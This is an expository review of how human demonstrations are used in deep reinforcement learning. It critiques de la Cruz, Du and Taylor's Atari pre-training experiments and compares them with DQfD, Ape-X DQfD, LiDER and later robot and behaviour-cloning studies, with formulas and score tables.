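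In Ms. Pac-Man, the agents reached a final score of about 8,000 with or without the autoencoder loss. In their conclusion, de la Cruz and colleagues credit the value and autoencoder losses together with the largest improvements, but these results support only adding the value loss. They didn't test actions and reconstruction without the value loss, which would have shown whether the autoencoder helps when the critic is untrained. They pre-trained one network on reconstruction alone and plotted its learning curve, but don't discuss how it performed.

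The effect of the value loss isn't cleanly isolated either, because adding it also changed the weighting of the player's actions. The gain over plain action prediction could come from better features, from copying a better selection of moves, or from starting with a trained critic.

The critic may matter more here than in the earlier experiments. Rewards in Ms. Pac-Man are never negative, so if an untrained critic's estimates start near zero, almost every return exceeds them. Self-imitation would then copy good and bad moves alike until the critic's estimates improved. A trained critic could make it selective from the start. But a critic trained on the player's returns might also overestimate how well a weaker agent will do, and the agent would then learn nothing through self-imitation from most of its early games. An experiment that copied everything except the value output would have helped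 to settle this.

In Pong, every kind of pre-training beat the baseline, but the gains were smaller and pre-training on action prediction alone led to the fastest learning. De la Cruz, Du and Taylor suggest that the extra losses added little because the main skill in Pong is catching the ball, which is closely linked to the player's actions. There was also little room for a higher final score, since a game ends at 21 points and plain A3C had already averaged almost 20 in the six-game study. The weighting may have slowed learning, because it discards the player's action whenever the return falls below the critic's estimate. The Pong result also counts against the concern that prompted the new losses, because features learned from actions alone worked best even though the heatmaps had shown the classifier focusing on the paddles.

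### Copying the network without its outputs

To find out how much of the gain came from features, de la Cruz and colleagues repeated the experiment without copying the action and value outputs. These agents started with pre-trained hidden layers but had to learn a policy and a critic from scratch.

In Ms. Pac-Man, both versions with a value loss did worse when the researchers left out the outputs than when they copied everything. In Pong, leaving out the outputs made less difference, much as in the earlier DQN experiment. The Ms. Pac-Man result suggests that the agent benefited from the copied policy, critic or both, as well as the features. Agents that received the full copy also started with higher test scores than the baseline, so their initial policy was already useful.

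In later work, Du and colleagues pre-trained five networks on the Ms. Pac-Man recordings with the same three losses and let them play without any reinforcement learning. The best one averaged 1,777 points over 50 games. That is less than half the demonstrator's worst score, 4,020, but about nine times the 198 that Pohlen and colleagues list for random play.

This is hard to reconcile with how de la Cruz and colleagues describe their method. They write that pre-training addresses only feature learning and doesn't help with policy learning, but elsewhere in the same paper they say it addresses policy learning implicitly when combined with self-imitation. Their results fit the second description better, at least in Ms. Pac-Man.

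They also propose, as a hypothesis for future work, a rule for deciding how much of the pre-trained network to copy. The rule is to copy all of it if it initially plays better than the baseline, and otherwise to consider leaving out the output layers. Applying the rule would require only a few test games before training begins, but evidence from two games isn't enough to show that it works.

### The claim to beat the state of the art

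In the abstract, de la Cruz and colleagues claim to exceed the performance of state-of-the-art algorithms with far fewer game interactions. The evidence is the Ms. Pac-Man score of about 8,000, which they compare with roughly 5,000 for DQfD and 4,000 for self-imitation learning. They read the two comparison scores off plots in the original papers, and the readings were about right. Hester and colleagues list 4,696 for DQfD, and Oh and colleagues list 4,025 for self-imitation learning.

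These scores come from very different experiments. DQfD is based on Q-learning, and Hester and colleagues took its score from the best stretch of three million steps in training runs of 200 million steps. Oh and colleagues used A2C, a version of A3C in which the workers update the network together, and trained it for 50 million steps. Neither agent used the transformed Bellman operator. Du and colleagues' agent that scored 4,975 used both the operator and self-imitation but no human recordings, so the stronger base algorithm alone matched or beat both published scores. We can therefore learn little from the comparison about whether joint pre-training uses demonstrations better than DQfD does.

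Almost a year earlier, Pohlen and colleagues had also reported higher scores in Ms. Pac-Man, 12,857 for Ape-X DQfD and 20,873 with a larger network. Ape-X DQN, a related algorithm that doesn't use demonstrations, had reached 11,255. De la Cruz and colleagues describe their result as comparable to Ape-X DQfD, but 8,000 is less than two thirds of its lower score. Ape-X DQfD scored only 1,881 in a second test that started from positions in human games. But the higher scores come from games that began with a random number of idle moves, as did the games in de la Cruz, Du and Taylor's six-game study.

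Their method compares better on computing requirements. Pohlen and colleagues ran 128 copies of the game at once, while de la Cruz and colleagues used 16 and describe their approach as easy to run on a single machine. They say they lacked the computing resources to run Ape-X DQfD. After discussing these differences under related work, they conclude that their method is "not directly comparable" to DQfD or Ape-X DQfD, but they don't include this qualification in the abstract.

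## How demonstrations have been used in deep reinforcement learning since

In their A3C experiments, de la Cruz, Du and Taylor used the recordings only before the agent began to play. The human player therefore influenced only the network's starting weights, which reinforcement learning could then overwrite. Some other researchers have also used demonstrations only at the start of training. Others have the agent keep learning from them throughout, or use a model trained to imitate the player to generate new experience.

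### Keeping the demonstrations

Hester and colleagues at DeepMind first released DQfD in April 2017, about five months before the first Atari paper from Washington State. DQfD stores the demonstrations in DQN's replay memory and never overwrites them with the agent's own experience. The network goes through 750,000 updates on the demonstrations alone, then starts to play and learns from a mixture of the demonstrations and its own experience.

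Each update on recorded steps combines four losses. One is the usual Q-learning loss, in a form called double Q-learning: the current network picks the best next action and the frozen copy supplies its value, which reduces overestimates. Another does the same over ten steps of reward, so that points scored late in a recording affect earlier steps sooner. A penalty on large weights limits overfitting to the small dataset. The remaining loss is supervised:

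supervised loss = max over a of [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, a*)

Here a* is the player's action, and the margin m(a) is 0 for that action and 0.8 for every other. If the network values the player's action at 2.0 and the best alternative at 1.5, the loss is 1.5 + 0.8 − 2.0 = 0.3. The loss is zero once the gap is at least 0.8. Cross-entropy, by contrast, keeps falling as the gap widens, so de la Cruz, Du and Taylor had to shrink their classifier's outputs before using them as action values.

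Hester and colleagues tested DQfD on 42 Atari games, with between 5,574 and 75,472 recorded steps of human play per game. DQfD scored higher over the first million training steps in 41 of the games than a similar DQN agent without demonstrations, which needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. It eventually beat the player's best recorded score in 14 games. A network trained only to copy the player scored lower than the player in all 42.

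The supervised loss was essential to the pre-training. When the researchers removed it in Montezuma's Revenge and Q*bert, the agent started with much lower scores and improved more slowly. They attribute this to Q-learning spreading unsupported estimates for actions the player never took. In the same two games, they tried an older method that only fills the replay memory with demonstrations at the start, and another that mixes demonstrations into every batch. Both did much worse than methods with a supervised loss. These results fit the weak performance of replay pre-training in Pong, Freeway and Beamrider.

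The evidence for keeping the demonstrations after pre-training is less direct. DQfD samples steps with large prediction errors more often, and gives recorded steps a bonus that makes them more likely to be sampled. With the settings in the paper, a recorded step with no error is about 16 times as likely to be drawn as one of the agent's own steps with no error. In the hardest exploration games, the agent sampled the recordings more and more often as training went on, and Hester and colleagues conclude that it must continue to use them. But they didn't test a version that went through the full pre-training and then discarded the recordings, so we can't tell from their comparison how much DQfD gains over a method that uses the same losses only at the start.

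DQfD also distorts the relative value of rewards, because it replaces each reward r with log(1 + |r|), keeping the sign of r. Ten dots in Ms. Pac-Man then count for 24 and a cherry for 4.6, although both are worth 100 points. Ape-X DQfD avoids this with the transformed Bellman operator. It also has no separate pre-training phase, and instead draws a quarter of every batch from the demonstrations throughout training. With a deeper network, Pohlen and colleagues' agent matched or beat an average human in 40 of 42 games and completed the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, which no deep reinforcement learning agent had done before.

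### Using them only at the start

Zhang and Ma (2018), in *Pretraining Deep Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning Algorithms With Expert Demonstrations*, criticise the 2017 Atari paper. They argue that its method suits only tasks with image input and a fixed list of actions, and that it does not account for the demonstrator playing better than the agent. They also call existing pre-training methods unsuitable for actor-critic algorithms, although the 2017 paper had reported gains with one such algorithm, A3C, in two of its three games.

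Their own method uses the demonstrator's superiority to check the critic. It relies on an identity:

J(demonstrator) − J(agent) = E[A(s₀, a₀) + γA(s₁, a₁) + γ²A(s₂, a₂) + …]

J is the expected return from the start of a game. The states and actions come from the demonstrator's play, but A is the advantage calculated for the agent. The identity holds because each advantage equals r + γV(s′) − V(s). When the advantages are added up, each later state's value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so all the values cancel except the first. This leaves the demonstrator's return minus the agent's value for the starting state. If the demonstrator earns 8 where the agent would expect 5, the advantages add up to 3.

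If the demonstrator is better, the true sum can't be negative. A negative sum therefore means the critic's estimates are wrong, and the method corrects them without needing the demonstrator's rewards.

The policy update makes surprisingly little use of the demonstrator's skill. According to the equations in Zhang and Ma's paper, it favours the actions that the agent's own critic rates highest in the recorded states. The demonstrator's action drops out of the gradient, so the agent practises in the expert's states without copying the expert's actions. Zhang and Ma report that the correction to the critic was always zero in the Atari experiments, so the demonstrations could have helped there only through this practice.

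They apply both updates alongside ordinary reinforcement learning and stop them early, because the agent should eventually overtake the demonstrator. Their demonstrators were previously trained agents, not people. The learning curves show faster learning in three simulated movement tasks and five Atari games. In one movement task, HalfCheetah, performance dropped when the demonstrations stopped, but the agent then learned faster than one trained without them. The method doesn't work with A3C, whose critic estimates the value of a state but not of each action, so they don't compare it directly with the approach they criticise.

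In a paper published in June 2024, Pettersson and colleagues asked whether brief exposure to demonstrations has a lasting effect. They adapted DQfD by removing its supervised loss and not keeping the recordings permanently, and got the mixed results in Car Racing and Space Invaders described earlier. Their procedure is much closer to replay pre-training than to copying a classifier's weights, so it does not replicate the earlier work. Hester and colleagues' results had also already given reason to expect little from Q-learning on recordings without a supervised loss.

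Pettersson and colleagues also watched how the agents played. In Space Invaders, the pre-trained agents tended to begin by clearing the aliens column by column, as the player had done in some of the recordings, while the agents without pre-training went row by row. After 20,000 episodes of training, the two agents chose their actions in similar proportions, and the researchers suggest that the pre-trained one had gradually forgotten the player's habits. They present these observations as curiosities that chance might explain.

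In *Pre-Training Deep Q-Networks Eliminates the Need for Target Networks*, Lindström, Ramaswamy and Grinnemo (2025) pre-train for a different reason, to avoid using a target network. This frozen copy of the DQN normally supplies its targets, but it lengthens training and takes up memory. They train the DQN on expert actions first, then let it learn online without the copy.

### Letting the copied player generate experience

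Du, Taylor and three other researchers returned to the human recordings in 2020. Their method, Lucid Dreaming for Experience Replay (LiDER), builds on A3C with the transformed Bellman operator and self-imitation learning. One of the 16 workers that play the game becomes a "refresher", which picks a random state from the agent's memory, resets the game to that state and plays on with the agent's current policy. If the new return is higher than the stored one, the agent learns from the new attempt and saves it in a second memory for self-imitation. In Ms. Pac-Man, about 40% of the attempts improved on the stored return.

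In one variant, the refresher plays using a fixed model of the human player instead of the agent's current policy. Du and colleagues made this model from the human recordings with joint pre-training. The table gives average scores, with the base algorithm in the third column.

| Game | Copied player alone | No refresher | Refresher uses agent's policy | Refresher uses copied player |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
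| Gopher | 451 | 4,291 | 6,619 | 7,776 |
| Name This Game | 1,491 | 6,787 | 8,333 | 7,304 |
| Alien | 839 | 3,559 | 5,065 | 6,262 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1,777 | 4,975 | 8,532 | 9,614 |
| Freeway | 25.1 | 23.1 | 31.6 | 31.7 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 174 | 0.25 | 988 | 1,812 |

Most of the improvement in Ms. Pac-Man comes from the refresher, which adds about 3,560 points without any human data. The copied player adds another 1,080. The recordings matter more in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare and the score nearly doubled. In Freeway, they made no measurable difference to the final score.

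A player scoring 1,777 could help an agent reach 9,614 partly because the refresher discards every attempt that fails to beat the stored one. Bad play wastes game steps, but the agent doesn't learn from it. The copied player also plays better than the agent does early in training. In Ms. Pac-Man, a much stronger refresher was only slightly more useful. When the researchers used a fully trained agent that scored 9,145 by itself, the learning agent reached 10,272.

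In Name This Game, the copied player worked less well than the agent's own policy. The agent trained with the copied player led at first but then levelled off at a lower score. One likely reason is that the copied player never improves, so fewer of the refresher's attempts are worth keeping as the agent gets better. That can't be the whole explanation, because the copied player helped in Gopher, where it was even weaker relative to the agent.

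Du and colleagues report extremely small p-values for these differences, but they treated 800 test games as independent when the games came from only eight trained agents per method. The tests therefore overstate how certain the smaller differences are. They also didn't test an agent that both started from the pre-trained weights and used the copied player as its refresher, so it is unclear whether the benefits of the two uses of the recordings would combine.

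LiDER requires a simulator that can return to any stored state. An Atari emulator can do this, but a physical robot can't put the world back exactly as it was. Du and colleagues suggest that a robot might return to a similar position instead, but leave this for future work.

They also propose using the copied player only until the agent outperforms it, then switching to the agent's own policy. Taylor and Z. Wang had already developed a related algorithm in 2019, Dynamic Reuse of Prior, which combines knowledge from demonstrations with a check on the agent's performance as it learns. Both methods use the demonstrator's advice only while it is useful, whereas in the earlier Atari work the researchers fixed its role before the agent started playing.

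### Comparing the approaches on robots

In *Rainbow-DemoRL*, Bhatt, Chou and Atanasov (2026) compared many ways of using demonstrations within one algorithm, soft actor-critic, which learns from a replay memory. They tested five pairings of a simulated robot arm with a task, such as picking up or pushing a cube. Each method kept the demonstrations for use during training, started from a pre-trained policy or critic, used a pre-trained policy to suggest actions as the agent acted, or combined these. The main measure was the area under the success-rate curve, averaged over three runs, much like total reward in the six-game Atari study.

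Continuing to use the demonstrations during training sped up learning more than pre-training on them did. The best method started from a policy trained to copy the demonstrator's actions and then drew half of every batch from the demonstrations. However, the methods that drew on the demonstrations in this way also made five updates per step instead of one and used five critics instead of two, which may explain part of their advantage.

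One method Bhatt and colleagues tested trains the critic to predict the demonstrator's actual returns, which is close to what de la Cruz, Du and Taylor did with the value loss in their joint pre-training. Yet copying the policy alone, with an untrained critic, was the only form of pre-training that consistently helped when combined with other methods. In Ms. Pac-Man, adding the value loss had raised the score a great deal. The robot results don't contradict this, but they suggest that the gain may not carry over to other tasks and algorithms.

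These are resemblances, since Bhatt and colleagues don't cite the Atari papers, and the conditions differ in important ways. They used 5,000 to 10,000 near-best attempts per task by a trained agent, while the Atari papers used a handful of games by a mediocre human player. The robot's input was its joint positions and its distance from the objects, not an image, so the agent had far less to gain from learning visual features. On harder tasks, drawing on the demonstrations mattered less, while an added loss for copying the demonstrator during play, similar to the one in DQfD, mattered more. Experience generated by a copied policy also became less useful on these tasks, because the copy played worse.

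### What makes a copied policy a good starting point

Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied the starting policy in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*. A policy that copies the demonstrator well can still be a poor starting point if it never tries the actions the agent needs to discover during reinforcement learning. This is most likely in situations the demonstrator met only a few times.

Suppose a player goes left on all four recorded visits to a state with six possible actions. Ordinary behaviour cloning, which fits the observed actions, gives left a probability of 1 and every other action 0. But the player may go right one time in ten, and right may be the better move. An agent that starts from the cloned policy and learns only from its own play would never try going right, so it would never learn this. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that there are tasks in which a small set of demonstrations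 omits a necessary action at least half the time, and no amount of practice with the copied policy can then correct the omission.

Their solution is to allow for what the demonstrations leave uncertain. If every way of playing is equally likely before seeing any data, the probability of an action becomes

p(a | s) = (n(s, a) + 1) / (n(s) + K)

where n(s) counts the recorded visits to the state, n(s, a) counts how often the player chose that action there, and K is the number of actions. In the example, left gets 5/10 and each of the others 1/10. After 400 visits, all to the left, it would get 401/406, or almost 99%. The policy therefore explores where the data are thin and copies closely where they are plentiful. The full method mixes this policy with the ordinary copy, and the researchers prove that the mixture's guarantee on initial performance is as good as ordinary cloning's, up to a constant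 factor.

De la Cruz, Du and Taylor had also made their copied policy less certain by dividing its output layer by the largest recorded value. But this softened the policy's preferences in every state, no matter how many similar screens the recordings contained.

A robot's movements vary continuously, so Wagenmaker and colleagues can't count actions. They train several networks on resampled versions of the demonstrations and measure how much the networks' predictions disagree. They then add more noise to the recorded actions where the disagreement is larger, and train the policy on these noisier actions. In one experiment, they let each policy attempt a simulated task 1,000 or 2,000 times and trained a value estimate on the outcomes. At every step of the final test, the robot sampled several actions from the policy and took the one with the highest estimated value. The table gives success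 rates in percent for three tasks with human demonstrations.

| Task | Practice attempts | Ordinary cloning | Same noise everywhere | Noise based on uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lift | 1,000 | 59.4 | 61.5 | 74.2 |
| Lift | 2,000 | 68.1 | 76.1 | 81.3 |
| Can | 1,000 | 70.3 | 77.9 | 75.0 |
| Can | 2,000 | 76.9 | 82.4 | 84.5 |
| Square | 1,000 | 44.8 | 48.1 | 52.4 |
| Square | 2,000 | 54.4 | 54.2 | 56.8 |

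The new method beat ordinary cloning in every row, most clearly in Lift. Adding the same noise everywhere also helped in most cases and had the best result once, so some of the benefit comes from making the policy less certain.

Developers of language models follow the same order. They first train a model to predict the next piece of human-written text, a form of behaviour cloning, and often apply reinforcement learning afterwards. Wagenmaker and colleagues cite several recent studies in which a lower cross-entropy loss in the first stage did not predict better results after further training. Sometimes models with a lower loss did worse because they had become overconfident.

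De la Cruz, Du and Taylor had deliberately trained their classifiers until the loss was close to zero, and A3C still learned faster in Pong. This is consistent with the language-model findings, because in the 2017 A3C experiments they copied only the hidden layers, so the classifier's overconfidence couldn't carry over to the agent's policy.
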